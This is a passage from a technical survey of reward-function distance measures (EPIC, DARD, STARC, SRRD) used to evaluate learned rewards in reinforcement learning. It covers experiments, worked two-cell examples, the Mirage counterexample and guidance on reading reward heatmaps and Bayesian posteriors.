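| Preference comparison | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state-only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state-action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

EPIC ranked the four learned rewards in the same order under all three coverage distributions, and each reward's largest distance was less than twice its smallest. NPEC was much less stable. The ratio between its distances for state-only AIRL and preference comparison was 96 to 1 with random coverage and 2 to 1 with expert coverage. Some of its estimates exceeded 1, which is impossible for the exact measure.

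Policies trained on the two rewards with small EPIC distances were good in both mazes, and policies trained on the two with large distances were bad in both. This is good evidence that EPIC can separate good rewards from bad, but weak evidence about finer differences, because the four rewards fall into two widely separated groups.

Within the better group, a smaller EPIC distance did not mean a higher return. The preference reward is further from the true reward than the regression reward is, but policies trained on it had the highest return in the changed maze. They did better even than policies trained on the true reward, and the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap (−5.22 to −4.88, against −7.14 to −5.82). The preference reward was probably easier to learn from, which EPIC is not designed to measure.

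Both AIRL rewards fail the retraining test. With the state-only reward, the policy trained alongside it returned −5.43, close to the −5.19 from training on the true reward, but a new policy trained on the finished reward returned −27.3. With the state-action reward, the original policy returned −5.05 and the new one −30.7. The EPIC distances would have shown both failures without retraining.

Gleave and colleagues suggest that the AIRL rewards are reasonable on the steps that AIRL's own policy takes and wrong on the steps that an untrained policy takes. The distances they report don't fit this explanation well. A policy that returns −5.05 presumably takes much the same steps as the expert, yet the state-action reward's distance under expert coverage is 0.93, which corresponds to a correlation of about −0.7. This distance is harder to interpret because canonicalisation averages over some combinations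 of states that the expert never produces. It is also possible that AIRL's policy learned its route from earlier versions of the reward.

The experiment doesn't establish that preference comparison is a better method than AIRL. Regression and preference comparison received fresh samples labelled by the true reward, while AIRL received only demonstrations. AIRL did have one advantage, since the researchers kept the best of five runs. The results are also from 2020 and reflect the implementations and settings of that time.

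### Mirage

Gleave and colleagues also designed a reward to make their own measure fail. *Mirage* equals the true reward everywhere except near one mirage state, where it is higher than at the real goal. The mirage state is on the far side of the wall from the agent's starting point, away from the best route to the goal.

With random coverage, Mirage's EPIC distance from the true reward is 0.017, half that of the regression reward. With expert coverage, the distance is 0.00005, the same as the estimated distance from the true reward to itself. But policies trained on Mirage returned −30.4 in the original maze and −29.1 in the changed one, about as bad as those trained on the worst AIRL reward.

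Neither set of steps reveals the problem because neither policy goes near the mirage state often enough. The random policy seldom gets round the wall, and the expert goes directly to the goal. The mixture gets there because the expert's moves take it round the wall and the random moves then lead it off the route. With the mixture, the distance rises to 0.397, almost the same as for the state-only AIRL reward.

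With random coverage, the 95% confidence interval for Mirage ran from 0.003 to 0.035, with an upper end double the estimate. For each of the four learned rewards, the interval was within 1% of the estimate. An interval as wide as Mirage's suggests that a few rare steps account for most of the distance, and a researcher who sees one should sample more of those steps. With expert coverage, this warning would be easy to miss because every value in the interval was below 0.0001.

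Gleave and colleagues point out that any test that treats the reward as a black box, including training a policy, has predictive power only for the steps it visits. But training pushes a policy toward high reward, so the policy is more likely than a fixed sample to reach steps where the learned reward is wrongly high.

Mirage is an artificial example, but similar errors can arise by accident. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) fitted a reward to the true reward's values on an expert's steps. In one gridworld, the learned reward closely matched the true one on such steps but computed something different. In a changed version of the grid, it would have led the agent to an object that destroys the goal, giving a true return of 0.

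### Choosing the coverage distribution

The slides by Gleave and colleagues give the rule of thumb that narrow coverage overestimates similarity and broad coverage underestimates it. We can check this with the misleading reward (1.01, 1, 0, 1) from the two-cell world, which makes staying in A forever optimal. With uniform coverage, its EPIC distance is 0.68. If 97% of the sampled steps are stays in B, the other three steps make up 1% each, and D_S comes from the same data, the distance falls to 0.39, although the reward is just as harmful.

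Narrow coverage can also make a useful reward look far from the true one. For one of their deliberately bad distributions, Gleave and colleagues confined a random policy to a tiny square that excluded the goal. The regression reward trains good policies, but its distance rose from 0.036 to 0.705 on this distribution, about the same as an unrelated reward's. The true reward probably varies so little inside the square that small errors in the learned reward dominate the correlation. Mirage, which is harmful, had a distance of 0.00003, so the comparison ranked it far above the regression reward.

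The paper also tried three other unusual distributions. Two paired states with independently chosen next states, which produces steps like teleporting across the maze, and the third came from a policy that heads for the corner opposite the goal. The paper says EPIC's ranking of the learned rewards changed under only one of the four distributions, but its table shows changes under two, the tiny square and the opposite-corner policy, where the two AIRL rewards swap places.

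They advise covering the plausible steps broadly. The regret bound gives no guarantee if the distribution leaves out a step that an optimal policy takes, and putting probability on impossible steps raises K and weakens the bound. A researcher can mix good and random behaviour, as in PointMaze, and add steps from policies trained on early versions of the recovered reward. Those policies tend to go where the reward is too high. Reporting distances under several distributions also helps, since Mirage's three results differ by a factor of thousands.

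D_S and D_A need broad support too. If one step's reward is wrong by λ, the terms that canonicalisation adds change by at most

λ × (1 + γD_S(x)) × D_A(u) × D_S(x'),

where the step goes from x to x' by action u. With 100 equally likely states and four equally likely actions, an error of 1 in a single step changes the added terms by at most about 0.0025. If half the weight of D_S were on the state where that step ends, the change could be about 0.125. One bad value would then affect the canonical rewards of many other steps.

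Canonicalisation also requires reward values for steps that may not be in the data. A researcher who has both reward functions as code or networks can evaluate any step, but a learned network may be inaccurate on steps unlike its training data. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) makes this objection and uses the environment's dynamics to reduce the problem.

The difficulty is greater when the researcher has only a list of observed steps with their rewards. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) point out in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* that a 10-by-10 grid has 10,000 pairs of starting and ending cells, but an agent that moves one square at a time can take fewer than 400 different steps. EPIC's usual estimator divides each sum of rewards by the number of steps a complete sample would contain, not the number observed. Missing steps therefore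 count as zero rewards, and the shaping no longer cancels.

They demonstrated this with eight states and a reward of 1 for every step, to which they added random shaping 1,000 times. Canonicalisation should have given the same value every time, and it did when all steps were present, with a standard deviation of 0. The standard deviation rose to 2.84 with about a third of the steps missing and to 7.36 with 77% missing.

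### How recent studies use it

Two recent studies compared rewards only on transitions from competent behaviour, the same kind of coverage that made Mirage look perfect. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) learns rewards for robot tasks from video and compares them with hand-written rewards, using steps from a policy trained on expert demonstrations. On four simulated tasks, its method had the lowest EPIC distance of the four methods compared, between 0.47 and 0.54. These distances correspond to correlations of about 0.42 to 0.56, so its learned rewards were still not close to the true ones. Another of the methods, ORIL, scored about 0.70 to 0.71 on every task, which corresponds to almost no correlation.

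*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) studies systems in which a language model writes a reward function as code, trains a policy on it and revises the code. It compares the best reward from each round with the benchmark's own reward, using 1,024 steps from a competent policy and 128 samples for canonicalisation. On ten robot-arm tasks, three of the systems had distances of about 0.2 and a fourth about 0.3, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. On four tasks with simulated bodies, the systems had distances between 0.3 and 0.45, compared with 0.74 for random rewards.

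More rounds of revision didn't generally bring the rewards closer to the benchmark's. Distance also didn't predict which rewards would train policies with high benchmark scores. The rank correlation between distance and benchmark score was −0.08 on the arm tasks and +0.08 on the others, though it reached −0.4 and +0.4 on individual tasks. The researchers conclude that the search improves the policy without recovering the benchmark's reward.

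This result does not necessarily contradict the PointMaze one, because the two experiments compared rewards with different spreads of distance. The PointMaze distances ranged from 0.03 to 0.93, while most of the machine-written rewards were much closer together, and ease of learning may matter more than such small differences in distance. Coverage may be another reason, because steps from a competent policy contain little information about how a reward treats the many mistakes an agent makes when it starts from scratch. Recalculating the distances with a mixture of competent and random steps would help to separate the two explanations.

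## Distances that use the environment's dynamics

EPIC's canonicalisation averages a reward over every combination of state, action and next state, including combinations that can't occur. For example, the earlier reward with an extra 100 for choosing A and landing in B can be changed to give the 100 only in cell A. No policy can collect the 100 in the original two-cell world, so the changed reward orders all policies correctly. But the 100 raises the average reward for steps starting in A from 0.5 to 25.5, which changes the canonicalised rewards of steps that do occur. With the four possible steps equally likely, the changed reward's EPIC distance from the true reward is 0.91, greater than that of an unrelated reward.

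Learned rewards are especially prone to this problem, because a network's values for impossible steps are more or less arbitrary.

### DARD

In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues proposed the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), which uses a model of the environment to choose the steps for canonicalisation. For a step from s to s' by action a, the transformed reward is

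C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S'') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S', A, S'')].

A is a random action, S' is a state that such an action could lead to from s, and S'' is a state it could lead to from s'. The calculation is otherwise the same as in EPIC, where S' and S'' can be any states.

Shaping still cancels. It adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the first term, γ²Φ(S'') − γΦ(s') to the second, Φ(s) − γΦ(S') to the third and γΦ(S') − γ²Φ(S'') to the last, and these sum to zero. This holds for any transition model, even an inaccurate one.

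In the two-cell world, DARD does not use the payment of 100, so the distance is 0. For the shaped, cycling, stay-put and negated rewards, it gives the same distances as EPIC, because the agent can reach either cell from either cell.

DARD doesn't completely avoid impossible steps. For example, suppose an agent moves one cell at a time in a corridor of numbered cells. For a step from cell 5 to cell 6, S' is 4 or 6, and S'' is 5 or 7. The last term of the formula pairs S' with S'', and one of the four pairs is a jump from 4 to 7. EPIC would use jumps between any two cells in the corridor.

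Wulfe and colleagues tested DARD on two simulated tasks. In Bouncing Balls an agent heads for a goal while other balls move around it, and in Reacher a robot arm reaches for a target. They compared several rewards with the true one, then trained policies on each. The distances below use steps from a policy that acts at random, and all figures are averages over five repetitions:

| Reward | Balls: DARD | Balls: EPIC | Balls: return | Reacher: DARD | Reacher: EPIC | Reacher: return |
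|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | 0 | 9.6 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Shaped | 0 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 | 0 | 78.4 |
| Shaped, with noise on impossible steps | 0 | 0.642 | 12.2 | 0 | 0.529 | 83.4 |
| Regression | 0.028 | 0.690 | 12.0 | 0.050 | 0.182 | 82.3 |
| Regression on shuffled steps | 0.012 | 0.014 | 11.9 | 0.031 | 0.027 | 80.4 |
| Preference comparison | 0.110 | 0.697 | 10.8 | 0.064 | 0.165 | 32.8 |

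The two regression rewards give the best evidence about the cause. Both networks were trained to predict the shaped reward, one on real steps and the other on random pairings of states, which are the steps that EPIC evaluates. In Bouncing Balls, policies trained on the two rewards did about equally well, but the EPIC distance was 0.690 for the reward learned from real steps and 0.014 for the one learned from random pairings. The size of this gap may not be typical, because the researchers deliberately gave the Bouncing Balls networks input features that are unreliable on impossible steps.

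In Reacher, policies trained on the preference reward returned 33, against 82 for the regression reward, yet the preference reward's EPIC distance was slightly smaller. That gap in EPIC distance is only about 1.5 standard errors, so it is safer to conclude that EPIC didn't distinguish the two rewards than that it ranked them wrongly. DARD separated them by nearly five standard errors, but its distances, 0.050 for the regression reward and 0.064 for the preference reward, are close given how much the returns differed. When computed on steps from an expert policy, the regression reward's DARD distance was 0.184. A DARD value therefore can't be judged good or bad without other values from the same coverage distribution.

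DARD did badly on PointMaze, the task from the EPIC experiments. A regression reward had DARD distances of 0.195 on random steps and 0.480 on expert steps, compared with EPIC distances of 0.015 and 0.034. The point moves so little in one time step that all the steps DARD considers have almost the same reward, and subtracting these rewards from each other leaves mostly the network's errors. Making the time step five times longer reduced the DARD distances to 0.016 and 0.048. For the same reason, the researchers had lengthened the time step in Reacher and added a bonus for reaching the goal.

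DARD also depends on the quality of the transition model. Learned models gave nearly the same distances as the simulator in most cases, but for expert steps in Reacher, the regression reward's distance fell from 0.184 with the simulator to 0.143 with the learned model. The learned model predicted movements that were too large, which put the arm clearly outside the goal zone, where rewards are easier to predict. The error could be worse in driving, where two rewards that differ only in how they treat collisions may look identical if the learned model never predicts a collision and the data contain none.

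### Canonicalise, normalise, measure

EPIC and DARD remove shaping, but neither removes next-state redistribution. Jenner, Skalse and Gleave (2022), in *A General Framework for Reward Function Distances*, criticised both distances for being ad hoc and for having "serious pathologies" in some settings. They proposed a general class of distances that includes EPIC as a special case.

The same three researchers were among those who then developed STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison). Skalse and colleagues define it as a family of distances, each calculated in three steps:

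1. *Canonicalise* both rewards with a linear function c. It must give two rewards the same result exactly when they differ only by shaping and next-state redistribution, and it may change a reward only in those two ways.
2. *Normalise* each result by dividing it by its size, as measured by some norm. A result of zero everywhere stays as it is.
3. *Measure* the distance between the two normalised rewards, again with a norm or something close to one.

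Their main example of a canonicalisation is *value-adjusted levelling* (VAL). Choose any fixed policy π, such as one that acts at random, and let V(s) be its expected return from state s under the reward R. Then

c(R)(s, a, s') = E[R(s, a, S') − V(s) + γV(S')],

where S' is a random next state drawn from the environment's own probabilities. The result is the return gained by taking action a once and then following π, compared with following π from the start. It doesn't depend on which next state s' the step reached, because the formula averages over all of them. Shaping cancels because it lowers V(s) by Φ(s) in every state.

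Suppose a slippery floor makes "go to B" from cell A succeed 80% of the time and otherwise leaves the agent in A, while all other actions succeed. The true reward is 1 for arriving in B. A method recovers a reward that gives 0.8 for every attempt to go from A to B, successful or not, and matches the true reward elsewhere. Averaged over its outcomes, an attempt earns 0.8 under both rewards, so every policy has the same expected return under both.

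If π picks cells at random, V is 4.40 in A and 4.51 in B for either reward. The VAL value of trying to go from A to B is

0.8 − 4.40 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 4.51 + 0.2 × 4.40) = 0.44.

The other three values are −0.44 for staying in A, −0.55 for leaving B and 0.55 for staying in B. All four values are the same for both rewards, so every STARC distance between the two rewards is 0.

EPIC gives a different answer. It treats both next cells as equally likely whatever the action, so its average reward for leaving A is 0.5 under the true reward and 0.65 under the recovered one. If the coverage distribution draws cells and actions at random and next cells from the real dynamics, the EPIC distance is 0.25. The DARD distance is 0.20. DARD uses the real probabilities in its averages, but it still compares the values that the two rewards assign to each individual outcome.

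A reward in this world has eight numbers, one for each combination of cell, choice and outcome. After VAL, only two can vary freely. In general, the number left is the number of states times one less than the number of actions. Normalising with the L2 norm then puts every reward that distinguishes between policies on a circle, or on a sphere in higher dimensions, and the distance between two rewards depends only on the angle between them. Angle is a sensible measure because a policy's return is a sum of rewards weighted by the policy's discounted step frequencies, so rewards that point in nearly the same direction rank policies in nearly the same way.

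L2 distances on this sphere range from 0 to 2, and some papers halve them. In the original two-cell world, the halved distances equal EPIC's. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* uses a halved STARC distance and says a value near 0.5 means that two rewards are unrelated, or orthogonal. With the L2 norm, the halved distance should be 0.71, since two orthogonal arrows of length 1 are √2 apart.

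### Soundness and completeness

Skalse and colleagues judge a distance d by how closely it tracks lost return. Let J be a policy's return under the true reward R and Ĵ its return under the recovered reward R̂. If two policies π₁ and π₂ satisfy Ĵ(π₂) ≥ Ĵ(π₁), an agent guided by R̂ might switch from π₁ to π₂ and lose J(π₁) − J(π₂) in true return.

A distance is *sound* if there is a positive constant U such that, for all rewards and all such pairs of policies,

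J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U × (max J − min J) × d(R, R̂).

It is *complete* if there is a positive constant L such that, for any two rewards, at least one such pair of policies satisfies

J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≥ L × (max J − min J) × d(R, R̂).

A small value of a sound distance guarantees that little can go wrong, while a large value of a complete distance guarantees that something can go wrong. The constants in these two guarantees may depend on the environment but not on the rewards. Completeness also requires the distance between two rewards to be 0 if neither distinguishes between any policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance is sound and complete in environments with finitely many states and actions.

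This *worst-case regret* is stricter than ordinary regret because it considers pairs of policies, so the agent may start from any policy and stop at any other. For example, the reward with a penalty of 5 for leaving B has an ordinary regret of 0. Suppose the agent starts in A with a policy that goes to B at once and, whenever it is in B, leaves with probability 2/9. This policy returns 8.33 under the true reward but 0 under the penalised one. Staying in A also returns 0 under the penalised reward, so the agent could switch to staying in A and lose 8.33 of a possible 10 in true return.

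The next table compares the two kinds of regret, as shares of the range of true returns from A:

| Recovered reward | Halved STARC distance | Ordinary regret | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaped | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty for leaving B | 0.53 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Cycling | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| Stay-put | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |
| Negated | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the four rewards that aren't equivalent to the true one, the worst-case regret is between 1.0 and 1.6 times the distance. Ordinary regret has no such relationship with the distance.

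Any two distances that are both sound and complete agree up to constant factors. If W is the worst-case regret as a share of the range, each distance lies between W/U and W/L for its own constants U and L, so neither can exceed a fixed multiple of the other. Skalse and Abate describe STARC distances as unique in this sense.

Two distances that agree in this way give 0 to the same pairs of rewards, and if one shrinks towards 0, so does the other, but they can rank rewards differently. If the factors are ½ and 2, one distance could put two recovered rewards at 0.3 and 0.4 from the true reward while the other puts them at 0.6 and 0.2. Skalse and colleagues call their result "essentially a complete answer" to how one should measure the distance between rewards. That seems fair for the question of which properties a distance should have, but a researcher who wants to know which of two imperfect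 rewards is better still has to choose among the STARC distances, and the theory gives no rule for choosing.

### Is EPIC unsound?

Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC is neither sound nor complete by these definitions. The slippery floor is a counterexample to completeness, because two rewards that order all policies identically have an EPIC distance of 0.25 there.

To test soundness in the ordinary two-cell world, suppose we add 100 for choosing A in cell A and landing in B, this time to both the true reward and the negated reward. The agent can't make that transition, so the two rewards still order policies in exactly opposite ways. But the 100 dominates both canonical forms, so the EPIC distance between the two rewards is only 0.02. Adding a larger number brings the distance arbitrarily close to 0.

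EPIC has a regret bound, and Skalse and colleagues extend it to all pairs of policies. EPIC's bound multiplies the distance by the size of the reward function, whereas STARC's multiplies it by the range of returns that policies can earn. Rewards for impossible steps can make the reward function huge while the range of returns stays at 10. Skalse and colleagues argue that the range is the relevant quantity, because losing 1 is a disaster if the best and worst policies differ by barely more than 1 in return.

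They also point out, in a footnote, that some of EPIC's theoretical results fail if the researcher canonicalises with one distribution of steps and compares with another. This happens in the two-cell world. If the impossible reward is 1,000, the EPIC distance over the four possible steps is 0.0022. The published formula then limits the regret to about 1, but the actual regret is 10. Using the same distribution for both restores the guarantee, because the size of the reward function then includes the impossible reward of 1,000, but the resulting limit is far too loose to be useful here.

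In EPIC's defence, it has a different purpose. Gleave and colleagues wanted a small distance to imply low regret even in environments that the researcher has never seen, and if the dynamics are unknown, no step can be ruled out. On the slippery floor, rewarding attempts and rewarding success are equivalent only while the success rate is 80%. Suppose it falls to 20%, and choosing A now slides the agent into B half the time. The best choice in cell A is then A, but an agent rewarded for attempts will choose B. Its true return starting from A is 7.14 instead of 9.09, so a distance of 0.25 is a reasonable warning to someone who expects the floor to change.

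Wulfe and colleagues accept that two rewards differing only on impossible steps could "justifiably be regarded as different". They object to treating learned rewards this way, because the learned values on such steps don't express anyone's preferences. Skalse and colleagues reply that a researcher who plans to use a reward in a new environment can calculate STARC with that environment's dynamics. They also describe distances that don't depend on the dynamics but have weaker guarantees.

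The case for STARC is strong when the environment is a fixed simulator, as in most tests with a known reward. If the environment may change in unknown ways, STARC's guarantee covers only the dynamics that the researcher has tried. EPIC covers more, but the two opposite rewards above show a limit. They lead to the same behavior on many slippery floors, where the 100 is within reach, and to opposite behavior on the dry one. A small EPIC distance doesn't show which of these situations the agent is in.

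### How well the distances predict regret

Skalse and colleagues compared the distances in randomly generated environments with 32 states, 4 actions and a discount of 0.95. Each state-action pair led at random to one of a few next states. They generated several random rewards for each environment, giving 49,152 pairs of rewards in total. For each pair, they calculated the regret between the optimal policies, along with 223 distance measures built from different canonicalisations, norms and metrics.

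With the L2 norm for both normalising and measuring, the correlation with regret was:

| Canonicalisation | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|
| EPIC | 0.778 |
| DARD | 0.782 |
| VAL (a STARC distance) | 0.856 |

If these are ordinary linear correlations, EPIC distance accounts for about 61% of the variation in regret and VAL distance for about 73%. VAL did better than EPIC's canonicalisation in 40 of the 42 combinations of norm and metric. Eight of the ten best measures used VAL.

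The choice of norm also affected the correlations. The L1 norm raised VAL's correlation from 0.856 to 0.873. For EPIC's canonicalisation, a norm based on the largest single difference lowered the correlation from 0.778 to 0.052. VAL's results varied less, as expected if all STARC distances agree up to constant factors.

The other two measures in the top ten used a version of VAL that removes shaping but not next-state redistribution. This version did as well as full VAL only with norms that weight each outcome by its probability and so give impossible steps no weight. Much of STARC's advantage here may therefore come from ignoring steps that can't happen.

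The experiment suits STARC in some respects. The dynamics were known and fixed, most combinations of states were impossible, and EPIC and DARD used uniform distributions over states and actions. The rewards were random lists of numbers, so the results don't cover the errors of trained networks. But the test used ordinary regret, which isn't the quantity that STARC's theorems bound.

### Estimating STARC in a continuous task

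In a small environment, a researcher can calculate VAL exactly. In a large one, the researcher has to train a neural network to estimate V for the fixed policy, then estimate the averages and norms from samples. Nyanhongo and colleagues object that this is somewhat contradictory, since the point of comparing rewards directly was to avoid training that takes a lot of computation. Estimating the value of a fixed policy is easier than finding a good policy, because it involves no exploration and the policy never changes. But the researcher must repeat the training for every reward, and the network's errors carry over into the distance.

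Skalse and colleagues' own trial in Reacher shows how large the errors can be. They compared the true reward with four others, using VAL with a random policy and L2 distances without halving:

| Reward | Expected distance | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|
| True reward with random shaping | 0 | 0.90 |
| True reward plus a second, less valuable target | Small | 1.26 |
| Random | About 1.41 | 1.38 |
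| Negated | 2 | 1.71 |

The researchers emphasise that the estimated distances are in the right order, but an equivalent reward is almost halfway along the scale. They suggest that noise always increases the distance because the estimate adds up absolute values. This would explain the first row but not the last, where the estimate is too small. Errors in the two canonical rewards probably weaken the correlation between them, which pulls every distance towards 1.41. The estimates fit this pattern, with implied correlations of 0.60 where the true value is 1 and −0.46 where it is −1.

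Anyone who reports an estimated STARC distance should therefore include a shaped copy of the true reward as a control. In this trial, a recovered reward with a distance of 0.9 would be as close to the true reward as the estimate can measure. Without the control, it would look like a poor match. DARD and EPIC both gave 0 for a shaped reward in Wulfe and colleagues' version of Reacher, because they need no learned value function. (The potentials were different, so this isn't an exact comparison.)

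### Recent work

STARC has been most useful in theory so far. Skalse and Abate, for example, use it to work out how far an inferred reward can be from the true one when a method has the wrong model of the demonstrator. Experimental papers still report EPIC. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* did so in October 2026, although its tasks run in simulators with fixed dynamics. A program that rewards progress between consecutive moments could give an extreme value when EPIC pairs states from different moments. This may have distorted some of the distances, and recomputing them with DARD would be one way to check.

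In 2025, Nyanhongo and colleagues proposed an alternative, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), for researchers who have only a sample of steps and their rewards. It averages over the next states that appear in the sample, like DARD, but also uses steps from the whole sample, like EPIC. This leaves some shaping, so the formula has four extra terms to cancel it.

Tests of SRRD on a 20-by-20 grid and a grid version of Bouncing Balls used sampled steps to estimate the distance between a reward and a shaped copy of it, which is truly 0. SRRD needed fewer steps than DARD or EPIC to come close to 0. When the agent could move only to neighbouring cells, the sample contained less than 10% of all conceivable steps, and EPIC did hardly better than a comparison with no canonicalisation.

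The paper also proves an upper limit on how much shaping each method leaves behind, relative to the size of the reward. SRRD's limit is half of DARD's and a third of EPIC's. Part of this advantage may be an artefact, because the measure divides by a quantity that grows with the number of terms in a method's formula, and SRRD's has the most terms.

In another experiment, Nyanhongo and colleagues used the distances to identify agents. They computed rewards from the behaviour of several agents, then classified each new reward by the agents whose rewards were nearest. They tested hand-written rewards and three IRL methods in each of seven domains, including StarCraft II and hospital records, for a total of 28 combinations. The average accuracy was 67% without canonicalisation, 70% with EPIC or DARD and 74% with SRRD. SRRD was significantly better than EPIC in 22 combinations and better than DARD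 in 24.

The gain was clearest for the hand-written rewards, several of which the researchers had shaped on purpose. Recognising that two rewards came from the same agent is also easier than predicting how much return a policy will lose, and the experiment didn't measure regret. SRRD removes shaping but not next-state redistribution, so it would still treat a reward for reaching B as different from an equivalent reward for trying to reach it.

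## Reading heatmaps of recovered and proposed rewards

A heatmap draws a reward's values as colours on a picture of the environment, so it can show where two rewards differ. A distance can't, because it reduces the difference to one number. Researchers draw heatmaps of recovered rewards, of *reward proposals* (the candidates a method considers before settling on an answer) and of whole distributions over rewards. But heatmaps of raw values can mislead in the same way as distances between raw values, because equivalent rewards can look quite different and a harmful reward can look almost the same as the true one.

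### One colour per cell

The simplest heatmap gives each cell one colour. This loses no information if the reward depends only on the cell, as in Cliffworld. Shaping can then usually change the reward only by adding the same constant to every cell, so if two heatmaps have different patterns, the rewards really differ. Cliffworld's learned reward values the squares below the top row almost as highly as the top row, so it works only when there is wind. In still air, an agent could collect nearly as much of the learned reward without ever going up to the top row.

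If the reward depends on the move, the researcher has to average over moves to give each cell one colour. Suppose we colour each cell of the two-cell world by the average reward for steps that end there. The true reward gives 0 for A and 1 for B, the shaped reward −5 and 5, and the cycling reward 0 and 0.5. If each map's colour scale runs from its own lowest value to its own highest, all three maps look identical, and a reader can see neither the harmless shaping nor the fault in the cycling reward.

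Plotting software often sets a separate colour scale for each heatmap automatically. The imitation tutorial draws the learned and true Cliffworld rewards in separate calls and passes no shared colour range, so the same colour may stand for different values. But a shared scale for the raw values can hide differences within one reward. The shaped reward needs a scale from −10 to 10, on which the true reward's 0 and 1 are almost the same shade.

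*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) normalises and rescales its learned gridworld reward before comparing it with the true one. The learned reward highlights both the goal and the cells on the best path to it. If the true reward is only for reaching the goal, the highlighted path differs from it, and the heatmap can't show whether that difference affects the resulting policy. The paper therefore also reports a new policy trained on the learned reward, which took the same route as the optimal policy.

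### Wedges for moves between cells

Gleave and colleagues show rewards for moves by dividing each square of a grid into triangular wedges around a central circle. The wedge next to a neighbouring square shows the reward for moving there, and the circle shows the reward for staying. A three-by-three grid has 33 rewards, 24 for moves and 9 for staying.

The two-cell world has only four, so a small table can replace the picture. Each row is the cell the agent leaves, and each column is the cell it enters. These are the raw rewards:

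| | True: to A | True: to B | Shaped: to A | Shaped: to B | Cycling: to A | Cycling: to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| From B | 0 | 1 | −10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cycling reward looks nearly right, and the shaped reward looks like a different task. Canonicalisation reverses this impression:

| | True: to A | True: to B | Shaped: to A | Shaped: to B | Cycling: to A | Cycling: to B |
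|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From A | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.275 | 0.275 |
| From B | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.225 | −0.225 |

The shaped reward is now identical to the true one. The cycling reward has the right signs for steps from A but the wrong signs for steps from B, where its policy takes the wrong action.

Shaping can put colour almost everywhere in a heatmap, which helps to explain why Gleave and colleagues' equivalent rewards Sparse and Dense look so different. For example, if the potential is minus the distance to the goal and the discount is 0.99, moving from two steps away to one step away earns an extra 1.01, and moving back loses 0.98. The two wedges on either side of the border between those cells therefore get strong and nearly opposite colours. A heatmap with many such pairs probably contains a lot of shaping.

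A canonicalised heatmap is good for comparing rewards, but it can mislead a reader who wants to know what the agent will do. The earlier reward with a penalty for leaving B, (0, 1, −5, 1), becomes (0.63, −0.63, −1.88, 1.88). From A, staying has the higher canonical value, although the best policy is to go to B. In this world, the canonical values measure how good each step is if the agent moves at random afterwards, and a random agent in B soon leaves and incurs the penalty. Gleave and colleagues print the optimal actions in bold on their heatmaps, which prevents this misreading.

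Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, look for the equivalent reward that is easiest to read. They search for the potential that either makes the rewards as small as possible on average, which leaves few places coloured, or makes the reward change as little as possible from one step to the next. In a 10-by-10 grid with a reward of 1 in one corner, they applied three kinds of shaping, one of them random, and each time the search recovered something close to the original reward.

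The simplest equivalent reward may differ from the original. In the two-cell world, the version of the true reward with the smallest average size is (−0.53, 0, 0, 0.53), which penalises staying in A and rewards staying in B. A researcher should therefore simplify both rewards before comparing them.

Jenner and Gleave learned rewards with AIRL and preference comparison, and these still looked noisy after the search. They take this as a sign that the learned rewards aren't merely shaped versions of the true one. The raw heatmaps could not have supported this conclusion, because random shaping also makes a reward look noisy.

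### Reward proposals in sequence

Figures that show reward proposals in order, such as successive samples from a Markov chain or successive training checkpoints, can reveal which parts of a reward settle early and which keep changing. But neighbouring panels may look alike only because the chain moves in small jumps. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) note in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that small random jumps produce tightly correlated samples, while large ones are often rejected.

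A figure that shows only the accepted proposals can be badly wrong. When a chain rejects a proposal, it stays at the current reward, which counts again. Suppose that, given the data, the true reward has probability 0.9 and the negated reward 0.1, and the chain always proposes switching to the other one. The usual rule accepts every move to the more probable reward and one in nine moves to the less probable one. The chain therefore spends about nine steps on the true reward for each step on the negated one, which matches their probabilities. But the accepted proposals alternate between the two rewards, so a figure showing only those would make them look equally probable.

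The accepted proposals, however, alternate between the two rewards. Averaging over the whole chain gives (0, 0.8, 0, 0.8), which has the right pattern, but averaging over the accepted proposals gives 0 everywhere, so the heatmap is blank.

### Averages, spreads and pairs of cells

Bayesian methods return a *posterior*, the distribution over rewards after seeing the data. Researchers often plot it as two heatmaps, one showing the mean of each cell's reward and the other its standard deviation. These maps may not show how the sampled rewards explain the behaviour.

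In Bajgar and colleagues' three-by-three grid, the agent starts in the top left corner. The goal, in the top right corner, gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, and the unsafe cell between the two corners gives −30. From 50 demonstration steps, their method, ValueWalk, drew 1,000 samples of the reward. They plot these as nine histograms, one for each cell. Most of the histograms concentrate around the cell's true reward, but the one for the goal includes both positive and mildly negative values.

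The demonstrator may head for the goal because the goal is good, or because everywhere else is bad and reaching the goal ends the episode. For instance, if every other cell gives −1 per step and the discount is 0.9, staying away from the goal forever returns −10, so an agent next to the goal would enter it even for a reward of −2.

In a simplified version, half the samples give 10 for the goal and 0 for the other cells, and half give 0 for the goal and −10 for the others. The mean is 5 for the goal and −5 elsewhere, which matches neither explanation, and the standard deviation is 5 in every cell. The mean and standard deviation heatmaps would be the same if the goal's reward varied independently of the others, but a quarter of the samples would then be 0 everywhere and give the demonstrator no reason to go to the goal.

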